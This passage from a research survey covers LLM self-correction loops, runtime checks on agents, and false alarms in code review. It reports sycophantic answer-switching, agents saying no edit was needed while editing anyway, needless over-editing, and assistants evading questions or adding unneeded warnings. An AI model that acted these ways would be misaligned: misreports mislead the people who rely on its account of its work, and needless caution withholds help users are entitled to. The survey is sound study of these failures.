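The quality of the checker mattered too. Qwen3-4B rose from 20.3% to 33.0% on the reasoning test with a checker of its own size, and to 41.0% with the 14B model as its checker, close to the 44.0% that the 14B model scored alone. The larger model may have noticed more errors, or its feedback may have given away part of the solution.

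Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors the model makes confidently. The equation checks don't depend on the model's confidence.

### Fixed checks and a statistical monitor

Agents that use tools leave other evidence to check. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two ways of using it on agents that collect figures with tools and report a total. A set of fixed checks recomputed the total from the tools' results and confirmed that the agent had made every required call. A statistical monitor learned what normal runs look like and raised an alarm when a run's text, word probabilities and actions became too surprising.

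The fixed checks caught 96% of failed runs and raised no false alarms on 63 good ones. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms on the same 63. Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so a later batch of 120 runs with new tasks is a fairer test. In that batch, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failed runs and raised no false alarms on 64 good ones. Even with no false alarms in 127 good runs, the true false-alarm rate could be about 2%.

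The monitor also needed separate training for each system. When Dubey trained it on one model's runs and applied it to another's, it raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Fixed checks avoid this problem, but someone has to know in advance what a correct run must contain.

To test repair, Dubey took 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged and restarted each from the last point where the agent was gathering facts. A fresh attempt can succeed by luck, so one group got no help beyond the restart.

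| What the agent received on the new attempt | Failed runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| Advice to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to recheck | 36% |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36% |
| The name of the failed check only | 45% |

Retrying alone accounts for about a third of the best method's 45%, so without that comparison group the method would have seemed responsible for all of it. Only the best method's advantage over plain retrying remained statistically significant after correcting for the five methods tested. Its lead over the general instruction is about five runs out of 55, too few to show that naming the check matters. Over all 120 runs, this repair method raised success from 52% to 73% and broke no successful runs, because the checks never sent a good run back for repair. A single author ran the experiments, mostly with small models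 on simple tasks.

Retrying could not fix some faults that were easy to notice. When a tool itself was broken, a new attempt returned the same bad result. The alarm was still useful in those cases because it stopped the run early, so agents caught in a loop quit after 10 steps instead of 30.

### Errors that agents fix unaided

An alarm is less valuable if the agent was about to fix the error anyway. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. With the help of two language models, they identified 1,403 errors and traced what happened to each. The agents recovered from 725 of them, just over half, on their own.

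Recovery was more common on desktop tasks (54.8%) than on web tasks (32.8%), though the two sets were run with different models and software. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 steps. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap remained on tasks where both made errors, which suggests that newer agents may need less help.

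These results change the opening calculation. If an agent recovers from half of all errors, including those its checker introduces, it completes 100 steps 61% of the time without checks, 86% with the better check, and 55% with the worse one. The break-even rate stays the same, but each check helps or hurts less than in the opening calculation.

Errors the agents didn't fix were often serious. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from only some, and 21% when they recovered from none. This doesn't prove that recovery caused success, because both are probably more likely on easier tasks.

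Ideally, a system would step in only when the agent is stuck. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. On desktop tasks, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 61% for always predicting recovery. It missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors that needed help, depending on the model. Duan and colleagues never intervened in a run, so their data can't show whether waiting is better than helping.

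### Noticing a fault and fixing it

For a system that waits for an alarm, the correction rate is a product:

correction rate = share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults repaired

In Dubey's experiment, the checks detected 96% of failed runs and the best method repaired 45% of those, for a correction rate of about 43%. Detection had little room to improve, but better repair could have more than doubled that rate.

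Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found the opposite problem. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including playing arcade games, managing the capacity of an online service and compiling reports from several apps. The agents improved the programs over many rounds until they scored well. In some formats, the agents also had to write checks that ran at every step and tested what the programs relied on. The programs then ran on their own, and the researchers changed something in the environment so that many of the programs failed.

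Programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did not report 52% and 55% of the failures in two arcade games, 64% in the online service and 89% in the report task. In a survival game, they reported all eight failures. Most of these percentages come from a few programs, so the exact values are uncertain.

Codex could usually fix unreported failures. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 of these in one of the arcade games, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in the report task. Some of the failures came from programs without any checks.

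The checks ran often enough but tested the wrong things. In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached another diver, so that check never produced a result, and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. A simple rule that raised an alarm when rescues fell below half their usual number missed only 7% of failures in that game.

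After the researchers added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call Codex back, the share of failures its checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the report task. Three openly downloadable models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the report task. When the researchers instead told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its checks caught every failure but also raised alarms on 99.8% of normal games.

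The researchers also calculated how much late or missing alarms reduced success over a ten-day period in which the environment changed before day four. The table shows how much of their normal success the failing Seaquest programs kept.

| What called the agent back | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% |
| The program's own checks | 46% |
| A general monitor trained on normal runs | 81% |
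| A call on the day of the change | 86% |

Keeping the program's own checks but replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point. The general monitor added 35 points, although it also raised alarms for most changes that did no serious harm. Cao and colleagues could measure the loss from those extra calls in the online service. There, the monitor remained the better choice until the loss from each call equalled 3.7 days of normal work.

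Better detection helped much less when agents were poor at repair. For Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, the general monitor raised the share of their normal success that they kept from 38% to only 46% and 47%, because their repairs rarely worked.

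## Why do models correct things that are not wrong?

When faults are rare, most of the alarms from even a fairly good check can be false. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are faulty, and a check catches 80% of the faults but also flags 10% of the sound outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 70% of its 135 alarms are false.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | True alarms per 1,000 outputs | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Share of alarms that are false |
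|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 93% |

The checker is equally good in every row. At a 5% fault rate, catching more faults would hardly help, because even if the check caught every fault, about two-thirds of its alarms would still be false. Most of the original check's alarms would be true only if it flagged fewer than about 4% of sound outputs.

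A false alarm does harm only if the revision that follows breaks something:

corruption rate = share of right outputs flagged × share of those that revision breaks

If revision breaks a third of the 95 correct outputs in the example, the loop has to repair 32 of the 40 real faults it found just to offset the damage. In experiments on code, models have often flagged far more than 10% of correct programs as faulty.

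### Asking models to repair working code

Wang-Lin and colleagues ran bug-fixing loops on 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each of 20 programming-contest problems. Only some of the programs passed all the hidden tests for their problem. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Qwen2.5-7B looked for bugs and revised the program, without seeing any earlier version. The model either rewrote the whole file or made a single edit to fix the most important bug.

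The table shows the results with randomness switched off. The rates are averages over every round, so a program that started out correct could break in one round and count as a repair when a later round fixed it.

| Model and type of edit | Started correct: repaired / damaged per round | Started faulty: repaired / damaged per round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edit | 6.2% / 29.3% | 2.3% / 26.1% |
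| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% / 16.5% | 10.1% / 7.3% |
| Qwen, single edit | 4.1% / 42.4% | 0.4% / 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% / 9.9% | 1.9% / 6.3% |

The researchers also ran every combination with randomness switched on. The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was Gemini's whole-file rewrites of programs that started out faulty. At the rates in the first row, a round of single edits would increase the number of correct programs only if fewer than about 17% were correct beforehand.

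With randomness on, whole-file rewriting damaged at most 1.6% of correct programs per round. Many uneventful rounds probably lowered this average, because a run could last 100 rounds with randomness on, whereas the researchers stopped a run without it as soon as a program recurred. The low rate therefore doesn't show that randomness makes a model more careful.

Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model has often learned one correct way to write a program. It can use that version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it makes single edits it has to work with someone else's version, which it may mark as wrong simply because it is different. They didn't test this directly. Some of the bugs that models reported had little connection to the code. In one case, Gemini reported a misplaced "break" statement and then proposed a replacement identical to the original.

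The models also never saw the problem each program was meant to solve. In one run, Gemini's reasoning included "Let's assume the problem is", which suggests it was guessing. A careful human reviewer might also misjudge a program without knowing its purpose, so this experiment can't show how models behave when they have a clear specification.

### An internal signal for "buggy"

Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked for the internal activity that makes Qwen edit. They asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug and selected the programs for which it gave either "yes" or "no" a probability above 90%. They averaged the model's internal activity for the "yes" programs and for the "no" programs, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a pattern that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activity to change its behavior.

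Subtracting the pattern stopped Qwen from editing, so it broke no correct programs but also fixed no faulty ones. Qwen also missed a typo it normally caught, reporting that the text was correct in a program that printed "Hello, Word!". With the pattern added, Qwen reviewed a program that correctly printed "Hello, World!" and concluded that it "is correct and contains a bug". The number of bug-fixing rounds rose only slightly, because Qwen began proposing changes to lines that weren't in the file, which ended the loop.

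The researchers conclude that Qwen has an internal representation of buggy code and that its false activation causes the needless repairs. Their method supports the first claim better than the second. They sorted the programs by whether Qwen treated them as buggy, so the representation would be active for imagined bugs as well as real ones, whatever led Qwen to treat the code that way. Adjusting it to reduce false alarms therefore also reduces correct detections. A separate signal that tracks whether a bug is real would be more useful, but the experiment did not look for one.

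### Rejecting correct code that meets its specification

Models can still reject correct code when they have a specification to check it against. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models a written requirement and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a yes or no, but 11.0% when also asked to explain and fix any faults.

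That experiment contained no faulty programs, so it couldn't show whether the stricter prompt also caught more bugs. A larger follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), paired each correct program with a buggy one and tested five models. The table shows how often each model rejected correct code.

| Model | HumanEval, yes or no only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, yes or no only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
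|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |

On HumanEval, the longer prompt raised the number of buggy programs GPT-4o rejected from 160 to all 164, but it also raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. At these rates, if only 5% of programs were faulty, about 84% of GPT-4o's rejections would be mistaken with the short prompt and 93% with the long one.

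The percentages depend on the setup. With a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 experiment but about a quarter in the 2026 one. Some rejections may also be fair, since a program can pass a benchmark's tests and still not satisfy a reasonable reading of a vague requirement. All five models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which may reject correct programs less often.

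Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections. The models claimed that the program's logic was wrong in 48.2% of cases, often without giving an example that would make it fail. They relied on unstated requirements in 14.1%, claimed boundary errors, such as using "less than" where "at most" was needed, in 13.2%, and misread the specification in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling models to ignore style would prevent few of these false rejections.

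### Does a request for review imply a fault?

The request itself may cause false alarms, since asking for problems implies that there are some. In Jin and Chen's 2026 experiment, a prompt that asked for explanations and fixes led to more false rejections than a yes-or-no prompt for all five models on all three benchmarks.

The prompt asked for the verdict first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was "no". If the models kept to that order, the request for an explanation and a fix must have changed the verdict before they wrote either. Two of the three steps applied only to faulty code, which may have suggested that the code was faulty.

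In their earlier paper, Jin and Chen removed the request for a fix and instead asked the model to describe what the program should do, describe what it actually did, and compare the two. GPT-4o then accepted 85.4% of correct HumanEval programs, up from 52.4%. But a model that accepted everything would have scored 100% on this test, so the new prompt may simply have made GPT-4o more lenient.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) offers a mathematical reason why pressure to change does harm. It assumes that a prompt encouraging change makes a model alter some additional answers at random. For example, if a model gets 80% of four-option questions right and the prompt makes it replace a random 10% of its answers with one of the other options, it loses eight percentage points from right answers and gains back less than one from wrong answers. The assumption is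 pessimistic, because a real review may pick out wrong answers better than chance. But it fits Zhang's result with five revision prompts, where stronger encouragement to switch broke more answers than it fixed.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. In their prompt for single edits, Wang-Lin and colleagues told the model that the program "may or may not contain bugs" and to write "None" if it found none, yet damage was still common. Jin and Chen's yes-or-no question also implied no particular answer, yet every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs on every benchmark. However, their instructions gave the model the role of a senior engineer specializing in code review, which may itself invite criticism.

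### Yielding to doubt

Another proposed cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to prioritize a user's approval over accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual and math questions, then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when challenged it apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, although an apology didn't always lead to a wrong final answer. Models sometimes backed down even from answers they had described as highly certain.

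Sharma and colleagues traced this partly to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 such pairs for 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user. People favored truthful responses, but agreement was also consistently among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. When the researchers optimized responses to score well on a model of human preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so the training doesn't simply reward agreement.

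*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests when in training the behavior appears. Developers first train a base model to predict text. They then usually train it to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and after that train it on preferences. The study compared 13 versions of openly available models from different stages. Each version answered multiple-choice questions and then faced a similar challenge.

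The base models usually changed at most 20% of their right answers, and almost none of those with the largest lead in probability over the alternative. The released models changed more than half of the right answers with the smallest lead, and between 6% and 52% of those with the largest.

This behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu-3 family, the supervised version yielded most often, and preference training reduced the yielding. In OLMo-2, yielding increased at every training stage. These results suggest that preference training isn't the only source of the behavior. Preference training could still contribute indirectly if the example responses used for fine-tuning came from assistants that had learned from it to please people, but the experiment didn't examine where the examples came from.

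Other studies that Yao and colleagues cite differ on when models learn to yield. One found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time, and another found that yielding grew mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues' main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so the results may not apply to large models that reason before answering.

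*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) offers more evidence that training style matters. Models trained to sound warm made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated false beliefs. They also made 6.8 points more errors on plain questions, so only part of the gap comes from agreeing with users.

Giving way to an objection can be reasonable. If people object mostly when an answer is wrong, an objection is evidence of an error, and a model should be more willing to drop an answer when it is less certain. The released models in Yao and colleagues' experiment partly fitted this pattern when the objection gave no alternative. But when the user replied "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option, they switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. Certainty made little difference for most of the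 models. OLMo-2 switched even on all the answers it was most certain of, though Qwen2.5 did so on only about a quarter of its most certain answers.

In an automated loop, the request for a review usually arrives where a user's message would, so the model may treat it as an objection even though nobody has questioned the answer. The results also suggest that a model may abandon more right answers when a checker proposes a specific replacement than when it only asks for another look. That could help explain why Llama 3.2 changed so many right answers to wrong ones in Reitich's experiment after seeing Mistral's solutions.

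Measuring how often a model changes its answer can hide how much a wrong suggestion influences it. Training after the base stage widened the typical lead of a model's answer over the next option by a factor of two to 20, which makes wrong answers as well as right ones harder to change. When a wrong suggestion came with the question instead of after the answer, the further-trained models switched less often than their base versions, although the suggestion shifted their probabilities at least as much.

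### Answers that waver

Some changes may come from random variation in the model's output rather than from the review. If a model has an 80% chance of getting a question right each time it is asked afresh, a second attempt will replace one right answer in five with a wrong one. To someone comparing the two attempts, this would look like a spurious correction.

Random variation alone can't explain a large drop in accuracy, however. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, a second attempt would turn some right answers wrong, but it would also turn four out of five wrong answers right, so the chance of a right answer would still be 80%. When GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions halved after a review, something else must have pushed it away from its original answers. Randomness isn't necessary for damage either, since Wang-Lin and colleagues' loops damaged many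 correct programs with randomness switched off.

All the trained models in Yao and colleagues' experiment abandoned loosely held answers more often than firmly held ones when the user merely expressed doubt. A review could therefore have little effect on a firmly held answer but change a loosely held one, for better or worse.

A model that is questioned repeatedly may eventually settle on an answer, though that answer may still be wrong. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) reports that repeated self-correction converges to a stable state.

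### Do the producer and checker share mistakes?

A checker that misunderstands a task in the same way as the producer will tend to approve the producer's mistakes. It could also raise false alarms, for example by misreading a requirement and "fixing" an answer that already met it. In Jin and Chen's 2026 experiment, the same four kinds of false reason were the most common for all five models, which suggests that switching models may not remove them.

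The evidence that models share mistakes is indirect. "The logic is wrong" is such a broad category that two models could both use it often while rejecting entirely different programs. Comparing which programs each model rejected would be a better test. Requiring two models to agree before changing anything would remove most false alarms if the rejections rarely overlapped, but few if they overlapped heavily.

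Shared blind spots also can't explain the damage in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment, because people had written the programs that the models started with. Tsui's "blind spot" results suggest that models may be more likely to find fault with unfamiliar work than with their own. The false-alarm rates measured on human-written code may therefore be too high for a model reviewing what it has just written. They are more relevant to a loop that checks existing files or another system's output.

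### Critiquing every response for harm

Self-correction for harmful content works differently, because a response can be more or less harmful and there is often no single right answer to spoil. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, developed a method in which an AI model critiques and revises its own responses according to a short list of written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. For each reply, the process was:

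- The model identifies ways in which its reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
- It rewrites the reply to remove all such content.
- It repeats both steps, with a principle drawn at random from the list each time.
- The researchers train a model on the final versions.

In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommended an app. When it critiqued its reply, the model noted that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. It then revised the reply to advise against the hacking for the same reasons.

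Bai and colleagues report that repeated revisions made the responses progressively less harmful, and that writing a critique first worked better than revising directly. They also found that some of the critiques were overstated. This is unsurprising, because the model was instructed to say how the reply was harmful, not whether it was. A model that follows this instruction has to criticize even a harmless reply.

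That presumption was usually correct in this setting because the original replies were typically quite harmful, so false alarms could affect few sound ones. The same instructions would be a poor choice for ordinary requests. Most of those get harmless answers, and repeated critique could add warnings or remove useful detail without making anyone safer.

The consequences of needless revision also differ from those in arithmetic or programming. A designer could reasonably accept several unnecessary warnings to prevent one dangerous reply. But an over-cautious assistant is less useful. An earlier assistant by the same group often refused to answer controversial questions, partly because the people who rated its responses had rewarded evasiveness. One aim of Constitutional AI was to produce an assistant that would explain its objections instead of avoiding the subject.

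### When a correction for bias goes too far

A correction for bias can also overshoot. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and colleagues tested whether instructions could make models less biased. On one measure, the instruction pushed the model's bias past zero and into the opposite direction. This is overcorrection in the strict sense, because the fault was real but the change went too far. An average can hide overshooting, since it may be close to zero when the model favors one group in some cases and another group in the rest.

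An instruction such as "please do not be biased" contains no information about whether a particular answer is biased, or by how much. Later researchers have questioned whether models can work this out for themselves. *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that moral self-correction is superficial, because the instruction steers the model towards acceptable wording without a matching change in its internal activity. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that bias scores can improve even though models can't reliably distinguish desirable outputs from undesirable ones.

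A superficial change can still be useful, since users read the response and not the model's internal activity. But if a model can't tell which of its responses are biased, it has no good basis for leaving the others alone. More encouragingly, Bai and colleagues' models picked the more helpful, honest or harmless of two responses well over 90% of the time on 221 comparisons. Comparing two responses is probably easier than judging one in isolation, so it may be better to ask a model to choose between the original and the revision than to assume the revision is better.

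## What happens when nothing tells the loop to stop?

A self-correction loop without a working stopping rule keeps revising after there is nothing left to fix. If its revisions respond to chance variation, they make the results less consistent, and some ways of adjusting make the results worse with every round. Factory engineers worked out why long before anyone tried self-correction with language models.

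### Adjusting a process that is already stable

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality management, demonstrated the problem with a funnel. As the Deming Institute describes it, a marble drops through the funnel onto paper marked with a target, and the aim is for it to stop as close to the target as possible. It usually misses a little. Deming called it "tampering" to move the funnel in response without first studying what causes the misses.

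Call the funnel's position f, measured from the target, and call the marble's random miss e. The marble then stops at z = f + e. The misses average zero, have a variance of σ² (the average squared miss) and don't depend on one another. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* compares four rules for aiming the next drop:

- **Rule 1:** Leave the funnel over the target. The marble's position is just its random miss, so the variance is σ².
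- **Rule 2:** Move the funnel from its last position by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction. The new position is f − z = −e, so the next result is the new miss minus the old one. The variances of independent misses add up, giving 2σ².
- **Rule 3:** Measure the miss again, but place the funnel that far on the other side of the target, ignoring where it was before. The next result is the new miss minus the whole of the last result, so the marble swings from side to side. The variance on drop k is kσ².
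- **Rule 4:** Place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. The next result is the last result plus a new miss, which is a random walk. The variance on drop k is again kσ².

Rule 2 does limited damage because each result contains only two random misses. Under Rules 3 and 4, each result contains every miss so far. By the hundredth drop the variance is 100σ², so the marble typically lands ten times as far from the target as it does under Rule 1.

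University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* works through 15 drops using the same random misses for all four rules. These are the positions where the marble stopped on six of them, with the target at zero:

| Drop | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −2 | −4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | −11 | 5 |
| 11 | −1 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 6 |
| 13 | −2 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
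| 14 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 6 |

Rule 3's swings happen to shrink over these drops, although they grow on average. A short run can therefore look as if the adjustments are working.

### Correcting part of each miss

A more cautious operator might offset only a fraction of each miss. Call that fraction λ (here it has nothing to do with the price of a spoiled answer). The funnel's next position is then:

next f = f − λz = (1 − λ)f − λe

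After many drops, the variance of the funnel's position settles at some value V. It has to be the same before and after an adjustment, so V = (1 − λ)²V + λ²σ², which gives V = λσ²/(2 − λ). Adding the variance of the marble's next miss gives the variance of the result:

variance = σ² + λσ²/(2 − λ) = 2σ²/(2 − λ), for 0 < λ < 2

Setting λ to 1 gives Rule 2 and its variance of 2σ². Smaller corrections add less variance, but any correction leaves it above σ². Values above 1 overcorrect, and the variance grows without limit as λ approaches 2.

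### When some adjustment pays

The result changes if the process really drifts. Suppose the funnel's mount also slips by a random amount before each drop, and the slips have variance ω² (omega squared). They accumulate if nobody corrects them. The same algebra then gives:

variance = 2σ²/(2 − λ) + ω²/(λ(2 − λ))

The first term is the penalty for reacting to chance, as before. The second is the penalty for reacting too weakly to the drift, and it becomes very large when λ is close to zero. In the table, ω² is one-tenth of σ², so a typical slip is about a third as large as a typical miss.

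| Share of each miss corrected (λ) | Variance if the process is stable | Variance if it drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05σ² | 1.58σ² |
| 0.3 | 1.18σ² | 1.37σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 1.47σ² |
| 1 | 2.00σ² | 2.10σ² |
| 1.5 | 4.00σ² | 4.13σ² |

The best setting for the drifting process is about 0.27. Leaving the process alone would eventually be worse than any row below the first. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013) describes a model by the statisticians Box and Luceño that puts a stable process at one end of a scale and a pure random walk at the other. A pure random walk is all drift, so the best policy there is to correct the whole miss, as in Rule 2.

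MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that the funnel's conditions are uncommon in continuous-process industries such as chemicals, where active control had worked well for decades. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, describe a General Electric polymer resin plant where operators controlled viscosity by changing the amount of catalyst in each batch. Some material stayed in the reactor between batches and the plant reused its solvents, so a deviation in one batch tended to carry over to the next. Deviations were therefore partly predictable and worth correcting.

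The operators' understanding of their own adjustments also mattered. By the plant's rule of thumb, each extra gallon of catalyst raised viscosity by 0.75 units, but Vander Wiel and colleagues' combined estimate was 1.5. An operator who trusted the rule and wanted to correct a shortfall of three units would add four gallons and raise viscosity by six. Doing that after every batch amounts to λ = 2, the point at which the swings stop settling.

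### How far the funnel resembles a language model

The closest match is a system that adjusts its own instructions or settings after each result. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* describes one that refined its own method of detecting symptoms such as brain fog. One iteration would overcorrect for the previous one, and attempts to guide the process made the swings larger. Letting the run finish and then picking the best version from it worked better.

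A loop that revises a single text or program can resemble the funnel too. A model whose answer varies by chance may "correct" it in response to that variation alone. A loop that works only from its latest draft, without returning to the original request, resembles Rule 4 because each departure from the request becomes the starting point for the next. Wang-Lin and colleagues' bug-fixing loops worked this way.

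But revising a program can fix it permanently, while moving the funnel doesn't change where a marble has already landed. The funnel's operator also knows exactly where the target is and how far the marble missed. A model reviewing its own work has no such measurement, so much of the harm comes from false alarms, which don't occur in the funnel experiment.

The variance formula also does not apply to right and wrong answers. If the correction and corruption rates are fixed, accuracy approaches a limit under repeated revision instead of swinging more and more widely. But other properties of the output, such as a program's length or complexity, can keep growing for as long as the loop runs.

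The question of whether errors persist does carry over. If a model uses the wrong date format in every report, it makes sense to change its instructions after seeing a few examples. But if it makes an occasional slip in a different place each time, changing the instructions after every slip is tampering.

### Ten requests to improve clean code

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents stop when there is little left to improve. The test used 60 Java codebases: 50 short, clean solutions to standard algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student projects. Five models worked on each codebase, OpenAI's through Codex and Anthropic's through Claude Code.

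A separate model played a developer who asked ten times for further refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing what it does) but could not say what to change or why. Only 454 of the resulting 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

Most of the improvement came in the first turn, when standard measures of complexity, suspicious patterns and maintenance cost fell sharply. So the code had minor flaws, and one cleanup was reasonable. But even if every session deserved one, the agents had little reason to edit in the remaining 2,700 requests, and they declined only about one in six of those. In later turns, they mostly added code and made its parts more dependent on each other.

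The next table gives averages for the algorithm problems. The amount of change is the number of lines added, deleted or edited, divided by the original program's length.

| Model | First turn without an edit | Change before that turn | Parts added and later removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 times | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 times | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 times | 1.5 |
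| GPT-5.4-mini | near 10 | 20.5 times | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | near 10 | 31.0 times | 13.0 |

The multiples are so large partly because the programs were short, some only 13 lines long. On the student projects, which had 1,395 to 2,065 lines, the models changed the equivalent of 47% to 88% of the code before they first stopped.

Some edits undid earlier ones. GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 classes, methods or similar parts that it had added. GPT-5.4-mini also restored parts it had deleted, a little more than one per program. These reversals resemble the funnel moving back and forth, though most changes were additions. Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 parts per program and deleted fewer than seven.

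A model that stopped editing could start again. After its first turn without an edit, Opus 4.8 changed the equivalent of another 6.7 times the original program, the most of any model. That comparison is a little unfair to Opus 4.8, because it stopped earliest and so had more requests left that could lead to edits. GPT-5.4 edited on every turn before the last, so it had no later turn in which to resume.

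### Saying "done" and editing anyway

Jiang and colleagues also report how often agents edited code in turns where they said no edit was needed. On the algorithm problems, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 36% of these turns and Opus 4.8 in 24%. On the student projects, Opus did so in 72%.

These figures are less reliable than the counts of edits. The researchers found such statements by searching the agents' reasoning and replies for key phrases, and they judged the search by how well it picked out turns without edits. It found 430 of the 454 turns without edits, but its precision of 72% implies that it also flagged about 167 turns that did contain edits. The researchers count those 167 turns both as errors by the search and as contradictions by the agents.

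Some of the flagged turns may not be real contradictions. An agent that makes one last change and then reports that nothing more is needed has not contradicted itself. Someone would have to read the turns to find out how many were real contradictions.

### Obedience or self-correction?

Because a simulated user kept asking for more, the experiment doesn't separate edits an agent makes because it believes the code has a fault from edits it makes because it was told to. Jiang and colleagues call the behavior over-compliance, and they chose a deliberately demanding user who never recognizes that the work is finished.

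They also tried a prompt that was just the word "refactor". Agents were often unsure what the user wanted, and some recognized that they were in a test. When a simulated expert instead gave specific directions, the agents changed even more code. That is weak evidence of a failure to stop, since a user who gives specific directions presumably wants the changes.

Giving GPT-5.5 more room to reason did not help on the one program where the researchers tested it, and the model undid and redid more of its changes. The study measures only wasted changes, because the researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after ten rounds.

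An automated program that asks an agent every hour to improve the code behaves just like the simulated user. The agent's edits end up in the codebase whether they come from obedience or mistaken judgment, so the mixture of the two matters less in automated loops than it might seem.

### Editing after the tests pass

Agents look more restrained when a task has a definite end. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. In 4,860 of the runs, all of the agent's own tests passed at some point, and the agent kept editing afterward in 62% of those runs.

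The researchers recreated the code as it stood at that first passing run and put it through the benchmark's official tests. It passed in 2,948 of 3,031 cases (97.3%), so the later edits were rarely needed to complete the task. In the other 83 cases, the patch would have failed without those edits.

This does not show that continuing to edit is safe, because Goel and colleagues included only runs whose final patch passed the official tests. Their sample therefore excludes runs in which an agent broke a working patch and left it broken. Comparing the 83 rescues with the number of patches that agents spoiled would require the failed runs as well.

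For 2,939 of the patches that already passed, the researchers recorded what the later edits did:

| Effect of the later edits | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed only tests, documentation or settings | 1,472 | 50% |
| Canceled out | 1,259 | 43% |
| Changed the program's code | 208 | 7% |

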